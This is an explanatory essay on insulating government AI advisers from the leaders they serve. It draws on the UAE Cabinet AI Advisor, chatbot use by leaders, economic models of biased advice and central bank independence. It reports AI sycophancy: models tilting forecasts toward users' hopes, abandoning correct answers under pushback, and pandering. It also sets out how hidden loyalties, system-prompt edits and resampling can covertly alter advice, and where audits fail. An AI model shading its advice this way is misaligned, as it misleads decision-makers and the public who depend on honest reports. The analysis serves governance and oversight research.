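# Keeping AI advisers independent of the leaders they advise

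## What AI advisers to leaders are and where their advice can be altered

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives analysis, forecasts or recommendations to a head of government or a cabinet. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has probably the most elaborate one that any government has described in public, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which its Cabinet approved on 2 September 2026. Leaders elsewhere consult ordinary commercial chatbots. In both cases the leader may control part of the system that produces the advice, and can use that control to get the answer they want. Human advisers have long faced the same problem, and states have protected some of them, such as central bankers whom a president cannot dismiss at will. Insulation means the rules and arrangements that stop a leader from changing the advice by controlling the adviser.

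Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet the following year (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, 2025). After a trial in Cabinet meetings, the government extended AI advisers to the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies from January 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government*. The September 2026 version has 32 specialised advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations "drawn from an approved set of inputs and sources", according to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid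 chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the system also works with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. At its September meeting, the Cabinet also approved a linked system for issuing its decisions, which the AI adviser supports. Two weeks later, the Executive Council of Abu Dhabi held its first meeting with an "agentic" platform, meaning one that can carry out a series of steps by itself (The National, *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*, 2026).

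The official account does not specify who approves the sources. It lists confidentiality of Cabinet matters and compliance with national cybersecurity standards as safeguards, but not independence. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared government platform, FedAI, with the aim of running at least 90 per cent of such systems inside secure government infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* reports that a new Cabinet-level authority will develop standards for auditing models while also speeding up their adoption. In *Al Bayan*'s *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), Emirati specialist Sultan Al Raeesi called for clear governance of AI in policymaking, above all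 for transparency, verification and accountability. TAG 91.1's *UAE and WEF to draw up global rules for AI* reported that in October the UAE and the World Economic Forum began to draft international principles for governments that use agentic AI in planning and decisions. No rule made public by the end of November 2026 appears to stop the Cabinet from altering its own adviser. Cybersecurity protects the system from outsiders, but insulating the adviser would require restraining the Cabinet itself, which an auditor that answers to the Cabinet is poorly placed to do.

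Leaders also use chatbots informally. In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to support his view that the heads of two investigative agencies could attend Cabinet meetings. The answer cited a statute placing both agencies under the president's authority, according to Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. Na Kyung-won, an opposition legislator, then asked Gemini about the matter herself and received a warning that this reasoning could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of framing his question to get a favourable response. Lee's office replied that he had used the chatbot to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, compares Lee with Donald Trump, who told reporters aboard Air Force One that he uses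 AI but, when asked how, answered, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

Jason DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, expects Washington to adopt something closer to the Emirati arrangement. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a "Presidential Model" with a central interface for the president, surrounded by specialised agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. The agents might mirror the Cabinet (one for State, one for Defense, one for Treasury) or divide the work by function, with one for briefings, one for legal analysis and one to challenge the others' plans. Separate data stores should keep an error in one agent from spreading to the rest. DiNapoli thinks the law leaves the president a great deal of room, because most restrictions on AI in the US government come from executive orders and agency directives that a president need not obey. The Fourth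 Amendment would still limit the data the system could use, and the Presidential Records Act might require the White House to keep some of the questions and answers. Congress could also make funding conditional on complete logs, but none of these limits would forbid a president from having the model tuned to his taste.

A December 2025 memorandum requires the AI models that US agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, as Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* explains. But the Office of Management and Budget, which issued the memorandum, is part of the Executive Office of the President.

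### One forecast on its way to the leader

An invented case helps show where someone could interfere with an AI adviser. A country's wheat crop is failing, and the harvest will be 30 per cent below normal. The leader has publicly promised that the country will import no grain this year. The cabinet has an AI adviser built on a large language model. Without interference, it will forecast the failure and recommend buying grain abroad at once.

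The forecast begins with source data: rain gauges, satellite images and reports from forty district officers. Suppose the districts are of equal size and each reports a loss of 30 per cent. The cabinet counts a loss of 25 per cent or more as a failed harvest. If an official in the agriculture ministry replaces ten of the forty reports with normal yields, the national loss drops to 22.5 per cent and the forecast no longer shows a failed harvest. This takes a few telephone calls and no technical skill. The ten officers could notice the change if they saw the figures for their own districts. So could anyone with separate satellite images, such as a foreign weather service or a grain trader. An external anchor, meaning a source of data or judgement outside the leader's control, is very useful at this step.

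The official can do the same thing less noticeably, without falsifying any figures, by removing the satellite images from the list of sources the adviser may use. The adviser then relies on the district reports alone, and perhaps on last year's, because this year's are late. This requires changing only one line in a settings file. To detect the change, someone would have to know what was on the list before, and few people do in a system built for confidentiality.

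Advice can next be altered in training, which happens long before anyone asks about wheat. A language model's responses depend on its architecture and its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers set the weights in a first, very expensive round of training on huge amounts of text, then adjust them on smaller sets of chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning. Few governments could pay for the first round at the level of the leading companies. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, and a small team with a copy of the weights could train the model on thousands of examples in which a good analyst plays down shortages. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that language models have biases on foreign policy questions and proposed careful instruction and fine-tuning to reduce them, though the same methods could also be used to add a bias.

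Nobody can spot such a change by looking at the model's weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. A tester who kept the earlier version could ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers, but this could reveal the change only if the questions touched on the altered subject. A hidden loyalty, which is a concealed disposition trained into a model to favour a particular person or organisation, is harder to detect because it might affect the model's advice only when the leader's interests are at stake. Either the leader's staff or the model's supplier could plant one.

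It is much easier to add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that most deployed models receive before the user's question and that the user often never sees. In a minute, an administrator could add: "Present agricultural forecasts in a way that is consistent with the government's food security programme." The adviser might still report the 30 per cent, but in the fourth paragraph, after three on the strength of the national reserves. Nothing in the answer would show ministers that the instruction existed, and the administrator could delete it after the meeting. The adviser's configuration consists of its weights, system prompt, data sources, filters and settings, and a change to any of them can change the advice.

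A leader can alter the advice without an administrator's help by changing the wording of the question. "What evidence is there that our grain supply is secure?" invites a different answer from "Will the harvest fail?", though every sentence of that answer may be accurate. Na accused Lee, who had no access to Gemini's weights or system prompt, of wording his question in this way. Models also tend to tell users what they appear to want to hear (sycophancy), so the wording can affect more than which facts the answer includes. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, warns that leaders may get their own assumptions back with the authority of objective analysis. Only people who see the question can notice this. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI governance, recommends in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026) that leaders show the prompt they used. When an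 answer is hard to find, she tries several independent models herself, preferably from different countries. Lee opened himself to this kind of check by publishing his answer, but outsiders have nothing to compare in the case of Trump's use of AI.

Even when a leader's question is honest, the adviser's output can be manipulated. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. If an adviser predicts a failed harvest in 70 per cent of runs and an adequate one in the other 30, a leader who asks five times has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent, of getting at least one reassuring answer, assuming the runs are independent. He can then keep that answer and discard the rest. An administrator could also install a filter that holds back any answer containing the word "famine". Both tricks take little effort, but a complete record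 of every run would expose them. Engineers can build such a record as a tamper-evident log, in which later changes or deletions leave traces. Hardware can also supply attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software and model it is running, but someone outside the leader's circle still has to read these records.

Advice can be altered last at delivery, by methods that long predate AI. An aide can cut twelve pages to one and leave out the harvest forecast, or the leader can read the forecast while ministers receive a different summary. A chatbot may also do the summarising. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that an official who asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area gets only a selection of the information. Anyone who has the adviser's full output can compare it with the page the leader receives.

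Retraining takes the most skill of these alterations. Most of the others need an obedient clerk or a single administrator, and two need only the leader. A law that protected only the weights would therefore leave most of the chain unprotected. It also matters who controls the chain. Google controls most of Gemini's, and Lee controlled the question and the decision to publish. When a government hosts the model, picks the sources and writes the system prompt, one authority controls nearly every step, and the secure infrastructure that keeps out foreign spies also keeps out many of the people who might have noticed a change. DiNapoli's proposal to divide the system into agents would contain an alteration to one of them, but would do little to contain an alteration to the hub, because everything passes through it on its way to the president.

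### Advising and deciding

In the wheat example, the leader remains free to read the forecast and import nothing. This freedom makes an independent adviser tolerable to an elected government. Insulation protects the content of the advice but gives the adviser no say over what the leader does with it. If the AI system ordered the grain itself, the same protections would prevent anyone from overruling its decision.

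The line between advising and deciding is less firm in practice. Albania's "AI Minister", Diella, was built to handle public procurement, which is closer to deciding than to advising. In the UAE, specialists quoted in *Al Bayan* say that the Cabinet's adviser does not replace human decision-making. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* reported that the strategic part of the federal programme runs under the motto "human leads, AI enables". Yet Fast Company Middle East quoted Sheikh Mohammed as saying of the wider programme that AI models can now "run an independent series of actions without human intervention". The Cabinet approved the system for issuing decisions in order to gain continuity and speed, and has not publicly explained how much of a decision a person must still make.

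A leader can also hand over decisions informally, by signing whatever the adviser recommends. DiNapoli cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would use AI insights to override a decision they had already planned, and another 38 per cent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. It is an open question whether the US Constitution lets a president hand decisions to AI in this way, though government lawyers have long held that a president cannot delegate some acts, such as approving a bill.

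### Protecting a person and protecting a system

The usual protections for human advisers depend on the adviser being one identifiable person. A law can fix her term, protect her salary and list the grounds for dismissal. If the leader breaks that law to remove her, others can see the empty office or the successor, and perhaps a resignation letter, and can respond. She also remembers what she advised and can tell a court or a newspaper.

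Somebody can replace everything that determines an AI adviser's answers while leaving its name, its place at the cabinet table and its protected budget unchanged. The leader's staff can make a private copy, adjust it until it forecasts a good harvest, and install it overnight. They can also keep the original running for show and consult another. A statute that forbids the "removal" of the adviser would prevent none of this. It would have to cover the configuration and specify who may change it, by what procedure and before which witnesses. Freezing the whole configuration would not solve the problem, because the model would soon be working with old data and known faults, and most changes will have honest reasons.

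Copying also has an advantage. A court, university or foreign institute that holds a sealed copy of the approved configuration can give it the same wheat data and compare the results, repeating the test to allow for randomness. This shows roughly what the approved model would have advised. A human chief economist can't be tested this way, because she can't return to what she knew last year or answer as if she had no fear for her job. The test is only as good as the data, and it requires a leader who is willing to release a copy or someone who can compel him to.

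That last condition applies to every protection. An institution's independence in law (de jure) can differ greatly from its independence in practice (de facto). If one of the district officers discovers the false wheat figures in a country with working courts and a legislature that can refuse funding, she has somewhere to take the evidence, and the leader may lose a case, a vote or an election over it. Bryson describes the general need as a network that holds power to account, which matters more the more powerful the person is. An enforcer is a person or body able and willing to penalize the leader for breaking a protection.

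A ruler is a leader whom no court, legislature or election can reliably overrule. Under a ruler, the officer may have the same evidence and an excellent tamper-evident log, but no independent authority to take them to, because the ruler can dismiss the judge and the auditor. Others might act, such as generals or relatives whose support the ruler needs, a foreign company that could withdraw its model, or lenders who want accurate figures before they pay. Each can punish a ruler but also has something to lose by trying, and it is unclear which of them, if any, would do so over a wheat forecast.

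## Why an adviser that answers to the leader shades its advice

An adviser who depends on the leader for a salary or good ratings has reasons to soften bad news, even if no one tampers with the advice or orders a change. Economists have studied these reasons since the 1980s with simple mathematical models. Most of the models concern human advisers, but much of their logic applies to any adviser whose rewards depend on how the leader reacts.

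### Cheap talk, yes men and viziers

"Cheap talk" is a message that the speaker can send without effort or penalty and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who reads the message and then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose the wheat harvest is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 (total failure) to 1 (a record), and the agriculture minister wants the leader to act as if it were 0.1 better than it is. Exact reports cannot last, because if the leader believed them, the minister would add 0.1 to each one. The leader would learn to subtract 0.1, the minister would add more, and so on.

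If each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the action it prefers, the minister can credibly report only whether the harvest is above or below 0.3. The leader then acts on the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for a low report and 0.65 for a high one. At exactly that threshold, the minister wants the leader to act on 0.4, halfway between those two values, so he gains nothing by misreporting a harvest on either side of 0.3. But he sends the same report for a mediocre harvest of 0.35 as for a record one. If his bias reaches 0.25, his reports carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed that an adviser can convey more information when his preferences are closer to the leader's.

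The leader does better if he can check what the adviser tells him. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, the listener can learn from silence. If a minister could prove that the reserves are full but doesn't mention them, he has probably found that they are not. An AI adviser that must cite sources the leader can open is closer to the speaker in these models, provided the leader knows which sources it had.

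The minister in the example has his own interest in the decision, but advisers without one may distort their reports too, as the economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). A manager who can't observe the truth judges a subordinate by comparing his report with her own rough impression. If he has some idea of what that impression is, he looks most competent when he moves his report towards it. Larger rewards for performance make him work harder to find the facts but also conform more, so a firm that needs honest reports may do better with flat pay.

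The people who rate a language model's answers during fine-tuning are in a similar position to Prendergast's manager. They can't check everything, so they reward some answers for agreeing with what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) attributes the agreeableness of chatbots partly to training on human feedback. Fine-tuning an adviser on the leader's own ratings would make this worse, because the model would have only one person's opinions to match.

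A ruler also has to worry that an able adviser will help overthrow him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why this leads rulers to prefer less competent people. Suppose half of all plots would succeed, and a vizier who joins one gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects to lose 5 by joining, so he stays loyal. A well-informed vizier joins only the strong plots and gains 10 each time. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal subordinates. Gehlbach, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, credits the two with the first model of this trade-off between competence and loyalty. One of them called it a toy model in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is poor at precise forecasts.

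In a later model, Egorov and Sonin added repression. Repression reduces the threat to the ruler but raises what he stands to lose if he falls, so he values loyalty even more and makes worse decisions. They cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Pol Pot's collectivisation as cases where better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a disastrous policy.

A ruler with an AI adviser can still face this trade-off. A forecasting system does not join palace plots, but people run it and ministers read its output, and a forecast that the ruler's support is collapsing is as useful to a plotter as to the ruler. A ruler who distrusts his staff may keep the best data out of the system, or deny access to the staff who could correct its errors. Either way, he loses some of the competence he hoped to gain.

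### An AI with two objectives

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to AI. In their model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that matters to the user. Its objective combines accuracy with the user's perceived welfare, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe. How much harm this does depends partly on whether the user expects it.

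Suppose the harvest fails in 30 years out of 100, and the adviser reports half the failures as good harvests. It then gives 85 good reports, 70 of them true and 15 false. After a good report, the chance of a failed harvest is 15/85, or 17.6 per cent. A naive leader assumes it is zero, never buys grain after a good report, and faces 15 failures unprepared. A sophisticated leader knows the true figure but can't tell which 15 reports are false. If he thinks grain is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 10 per cent, he will buy it every year, as he would with no adviser.

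Egorov and Sonin found the same pattern in their more general model. Sophisticated users correct for the AI's predictable tilt toward their politics, but they still learn less than they would from honest advice because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Naive users mistake the tilt for information, so their political preferences shape what they believe is true.

Sophistication can even make the AI's messages less informative. A small calculation shows one way this could happen. Let *x* be the true percentage loss of the harvest, *m* the loss that the AI reports, and *b* the loss that the leader believes after reading the report. Suppose the AI's training leads it to choose the *m* that minimises

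(*m* − *x*)² + 0.16*b*²

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises alarming the leader. A naive leader believes the report, so *b* = *m* and the AI's best report is *x*/1.16, which turns a loss of 30 per cent into 26. A leader who has noticed the habit scales each report back up. Each reported point then alarms him more, so the AI does better by lowering its reports further. The process settles at a report of 24, which the leader correctly reads as 30. He is right on average, but the report now changes by only 0.80 points for each point of real loss, compared with 0.86 for a naive leader, and scaling it up increases any random error in it by a quarter.

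In the 2026 model, users who already know more receive more informative and less tilted advice. An outside source of information, such as a foreign satellite service, could therefore give the adviser less reason to tilt its advice, as well as letting the leader check that advice.

The distortion does the most damage when what a user believes differs from what he would like to believe. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, an account for general readers, Egorov and Sonin (2026) contrast this with the familiar worry about echo chambers. If a user already believes what he would like to believe, the AI has little reason to pander. People who are torn between the two and unsure of the truth are most at risk, and Egorov thinks they are also the most likely to consult an AI. The leader who promised to import no grain and now suspects that the crop is failing is in this position.

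Egorov and Sonin also propose a way to measure how far an AI's answers respond to the facts, even when the tester can't change the facts. The tester separately varies what the user claims to prefer and what the user claims to believe. Suppose, for example, that a forecast is a weighted average of the true harvest, the harvest the user hopes for and the harvest the user expects, with weights that add up to one. If raising the stated hope by 10 points raises the forecast by 3, and raising the stated expectation by 10 points raises it by 2, then hope has a weight of 0.3 and expectation 0.2, which leaves 0.5 for the facts. If the true harvest is 30 per cent below normal, and the leader hopes for a normal one but expects a shortfall of 10 per cent, this adviser will forecast a shortfall of 17 per cent.

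This test would be practical for an auditor, who needs only permission to question the deployed system. But comparing the answers would not reveal a system prompt instruction to present every forecast favourably, because that would raise all the answers by the same amount, whatever the user claimed to hope or expect. To detect it, the auditor would need the system prompt or the answers of an unaltered copy.

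### What happens when people take sycophantic advice

Experiments on ordinary users at first seem more hopeful than the models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,500 participants ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market, sharing money with another person and supporting public policies. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model prompted to be more sycophantic, and recorded their final choices.

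The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. This effect was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the chats had the opposite effect in only one. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. The sycophantic prompt widened the gap in arguments to 59 points and weakened the moderating effect, but choices were still not significantly further apart than those of people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82 per cent expected the ordinary model to push choices apart.

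Batista and Griffiths got a much bleaker result with a puzzle. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" and receives 8, 10, 12 will feel encouraged, even though those numbers fit both the guess and the true rule. When the model chose examples to confirm the participant's guess, 8.4 per cent of participants found the rule. When it had no special instructions about which examples to choose, they did no better, with 5.9 per cent finding it. When it took even numbers from a random list, regardless of the guess, 29.5 per cent succeeded. The unmodified model also raised participants' confidence about as much as an openly sycophantic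 one did.

Even a perfectly rational user would fall into this trap. Suppose a user's current belief in each hypothesis *h*, given the evidence *d*₀, is p(*h* | *d*₀). The user picks a guess in proportion to those beliefs, and the AI supplies an example *d*₁ generated as though the guess were true. If the user treats the example as fresh evidence, then

E[p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = p(*h* | *d*₀)

where E is the average over guesses and examples. On average, users believe after the chat what they believed before it. Yet each individual sees confirmation pile up for one particular guess, and so grows surer of it.

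Both findings can hold because the two kinds of advice differed in content. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants received arguments and facts they hadn't considered, and even a slanted selection included enough of these to improve their choices. In the puzzle, participants could learn only from examples, which the model chose to suit their guesses. A leader who asks for the evidence for and against a grain import is closer to the first case, while one who repeatedly asks the adviser to find signs that the reserves will last is closer to the second. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a test on 3,793 British and American adults, found that AI advice can reduce some well-known decision biases, but that the effect also depends on the bias and on how the advice reaches the user.

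Users became more confident in both experiments, but more accurate only in Conlon and Schwardmann's. A leader's growing confidence in his adviser is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good. Having the adviser argue against the leader may not help much either. When Batista and Griffiths told the model to supply examples that contradicted the participant's guess, only 14.1 per cent of participants found the rule, about half the rate with random examples. DiNapoli proposes an agent to challenge the other agents' plans, but it might do less good than data selected without regard to the leader's opinion.

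The evidence also conflicts on whether users want to be flattered. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AI models endorse users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans do when people ask for personal advice. In their two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, but participants trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, liked the more sycophantic model less and found it less useful. The results most likely differ because Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic answers with answers that avoided flattery, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a model that already flattered users heavily. They suggest that today's models may already be close to the level of flattery users like best.

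### From ordinary users to leaders

None of these experiments involved heads of government, and several differences make a leader's case worse. An AI model has to infer most users' opinions from a few hints. Even so, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found that ChatGPT's answers shifted by 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. In the days before the 2026 US midterms, 160 people put the same election questions to their own accounts with memory on and with memory off. The effect is small and preliminary, and it came mainly from emphasis. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting recommended a candidate outright. But a leader's party, promises and record are public, so an adviser that can identify the leader needs no hints, and turning off its memory would not hide the leader's opinions. *AI Pandering*,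 a study of simulated users, also found that models pander most to those with extreme opinions.

A leader's rank may also lead an AI adviser to shade its advice, though the evidence is thin. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a test by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed climate answers that 15 models had got right, sometimes posing as experts. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. In a small test on one model, Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found no clear effect from stating a user's seniority. Luthra also found that an instruction to be honest produced some pushback, which faded within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the original line. If this holds more widely, a leader can't secure candour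 by asking for it once at the start of a long conversation.

The most important difference is that a leader whose staff run the adviser can change its prompt, and Conlon and Schwardmann roughly doubled their model's sycophancy with such a change. But a leader also has ministries, embassies and human experts, and according to Egorov and Sonin's account, a better-informed user should get less tilted advice. The reassuring results probably apply fairly well to a leader who asks an unmodified model an open question, but they are a poor guide to one who has made a public promise, controls the system prompt and hears mainly from people who fear him.

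### When a ruler would want the truth

Fear cuts a ruler off from information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma: repression silences discontent, so the ruler no longer knows how much of it there is and becomes less secure. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, observe that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal and incompetent subordinates, even though their survival depends on knowing what people want. Repression also corrupts the data that any adviser would use.

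Gehlbach and colleagues (2025), in *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?*, find that the dilemma is real but that rulers can ease it. It arises when a regime is so repressive that neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. He must then decide whether to mobilise his security forces without knowing whether there is a threat. Suppose an uprising threatens in one year out of ten, and the ruler loses 2 units if he mobilises and 30 if an uprising catches him unprepared. Holding back would lose him 3 units a year on average, so he mobilises every year, even though there is no threat in nine years out of ten. An adviser who could identify the dangerous year would cut his average annual loss from 2 units to 0.2.

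Rulers can get some of this information from semi-competitive elections, which reveal discontent in a controlled way. Gehlbach and colleagues show that such methods can allow a ruler to repress more. An honest AI adviser might have the same effect. Insulating the adviser from the ruler would improve the ruler's information but would not necessarily benefit the people he governs.

A leader has good reason to want honest advice when it could change his decision, when a mistake would do serious damage and when nobody else will see the answer. He has less reason when he has already decided, when he is consulting the adviser mainly to have something to show others, or when ministers who see the forecast might conclude that he is failing. He can therefore want an accurate forecast in private and a comforting one for his cabinet.

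Even a ruler who wants the truth may be unable to get it. The engineers who maintain the adviser and the officials who supply its data have to guess how he will react to bad news. He can promise to leave the adviser alone, but only before he knows what it will forecast. Suppose honest advice is worth 2 a year to him and suppressing an embarrassing forecast is worth 6 today. If he suppresses it, his staff will notice and shade all the advice from then on. If his probability of staying in power from each year to the next is *s*, the future honesty he gives up is worth 2*s*/(1 − *s*). That is 18 at *s* = 0.9, so he leaves the forecast alone, but only 3 at *s* = 0.6, so he suppresses it. His promise is least believable when he is in danger of losing power, which is also when he most needs the truth. If he could alter the adviser in secret, he would lose nothing by doing so, and staff who knew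 that would have no reason to believe his promise, however secure he was.

A ruler could make the promise believable by giving someone else the power to enforce it. Egorov and Sonin explain why rulers seldom do this. Authoritarian leaders face fewer constraints than democratic ones, so they find it harder to commit themselves, and they avoid creating institutions that would limit their freedom. A ruler may refuse to share some power even when he sees that he would gain from it, because those who receive it could use it to take the rest. Strong ruling parties have eased the problem in some countries. But an auditor who could block changes to the adviser's configuration would hold a veto over the ruler, who would have to trust the auditor never to use it for anything else. Signing a law to protect the adviser is a smaller step for an elected leader, because the courts and legislature that would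 enforce it already limit what he can do.

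## Protecting the adviser from dismissal: central banks and inspectors general

Governments have long had a similar problem with interest rates. A leader who promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise before an election, when cheap credit would please voters. Many countries have therefore handed interest rates to a central bank whose governors the leader cannot easily dismiss. The laws protecting those governors are the most developed model for protecting an adviser's office. US inspectors general, who audit the executive branch from inside it, are in some ways a closer match for an AI adviser, because they report and recommend but do not decide.

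### Why governments tie their own hands

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called the problem time inconsistency: the policy that is best to announce stops being best once people have acted on the announcement. Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of their model, the government tries to minimise

½*a*π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

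where π is inflation in per cent and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages. The number *a* measures how much the government dislikes inflation. The number *b* measures how much it gains from surprise inflation, which makes labour cheaper for a while and so raises employment.

Suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 4. If people expect no inflation, the government can keep its word and lose nothing, or it can create 4 per cent inflation and gain 8. But workers can work this out too, so they expect 4 per cent and ask for higher wages. The government still creates 4 per cent inflation, but it no longer surprises anyone, and the government loses 8. Going back to zero inflation at that point would double the loss to 16, because employers would still have to pay the higher wages.

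Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If the banker's *a* is 4, inflation settles at 1 per cent, and the government's loss by its own measure falls from 8 to 0.5, but such a banker does less for employment in a slump. The arrangement fails if the government can dismiss the banker in a year when it would gain from surprise inflation, because people who foresee the dismissal will expect 4 per cent inflation again.

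Staff who shade an AI adviser's output because they expect the leader to suppress bad news are like the workers, so a law that stopped him from suppressing it could leave him better off. The analogy is imperfect because a central bank removes the temptation by taking the decision away from the government, whereas an adviser leaves the leader free to decide. Also, anyone can compare each month's inflation with the promise, but few people could tell that a forecast differed from the one the adviser would otherwise have given.

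In 1994 Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished between a central bank's goal independence, the freedom to choose its aim, and its instrument independence, the freedom to choose the means. This distinction helps to show what a leader may still control. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, currently 2 per cent, and the Bank sets the interest rate, so it has only instrument independence. The European Central Bank has somewhat more freedom, because the European treaties make price stability its main aim but the bank itself chose the numerical inflation target.

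An AI adviser needs only instrument independence. In the wheat example, the leader may properly tell it to compare only plans without grain imports, or to treat farm jobs as more important than food prices. Telling it to present forecasts in line with the government's food programme is different, because that interferes with what the adviser reports as fact. Some settings are harder to classify. The threshold for a failed harvest, a 25 per cent loss, is partly a factual matter and partly a judgement about how much hunger is tolerable, and a leader could do a lot of damage by raising it to 35 per cent.

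### How a law protects an office

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, has most of the usual protections. Its board has seven governors who serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause" (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). The president nominates each governor and the Senate must confirm them, which makes it harder to appoint a loyalist. This helps little when one party controls both the presidency and the Senate. One term ends every two years, so a president needs eight years to choose a majority if nobody leaves early.

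Long terms also reduce the pressure to win reappointment. An official whose four-year term is up for renewal has to keep the leader happy in the third year, even if the law forbids dismissal. The Fed also pays its own costs, mainly out of interest on the securities it holds, so a hostile president or Congress cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. Congress has given it a fairly narrow mandate to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. This makes failure easier to recognise, which leaves a leader fewer excuses for calling a disagreement misconduct.

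Economists have tried to put a number on such laws. The best-known index comes from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They coded the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 questions, scored each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1, and combined the answers in four groups:

| Group | What the questions cover | Weight |
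|---|---|---|
| Governor | Length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, whether the governor may hold another government post | 0.20 |
| Policy | Who sets monetary policy, who prevails in a dispute, the bank's part in the government's budget | 0.15 |
| Objectives | How much priority the law gives to price stability | 0.15 |
| Lending | How strictly the law limits the bank's loans to the government | 0.50 |

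Under a hypothetical law, the governor serves six years (0.75), the cabinet appoints her collectively (0.25), the government can dismiss her only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83), and she may not hold another government post (1.00). This group of scores averages 0.71, which adds 0.14 to the index. If the law scores 0.60 on policy, 0.60 on objectives and 0.30 on lending, those groups add 0.09, 0.09 and 0.15, for a total of 0.47.

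If parliament then amended the law so that the government could dismiss the governor whenever it liked, her dismissal score would fall from 0.83 to zero, but the index would fall only to 0.43. Stricter limits on lending, raising that group from 0.30 to 0.70, would add 0.20. The index therefore gives little weight to protecting the governor and a great deal to limiting what the government can demand of the bank, whoever runs it. That weighting seems about right for an AI adviser too, since the leader can leave the office untouched and change the AI that fills it. But a single total can hide a serious weakness, because a law with excellent lending rules may protect very little if the governor can lose her job overnight. The index also measures only the text of a law, which a ruler may ignore.

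### Auditors inside the executive

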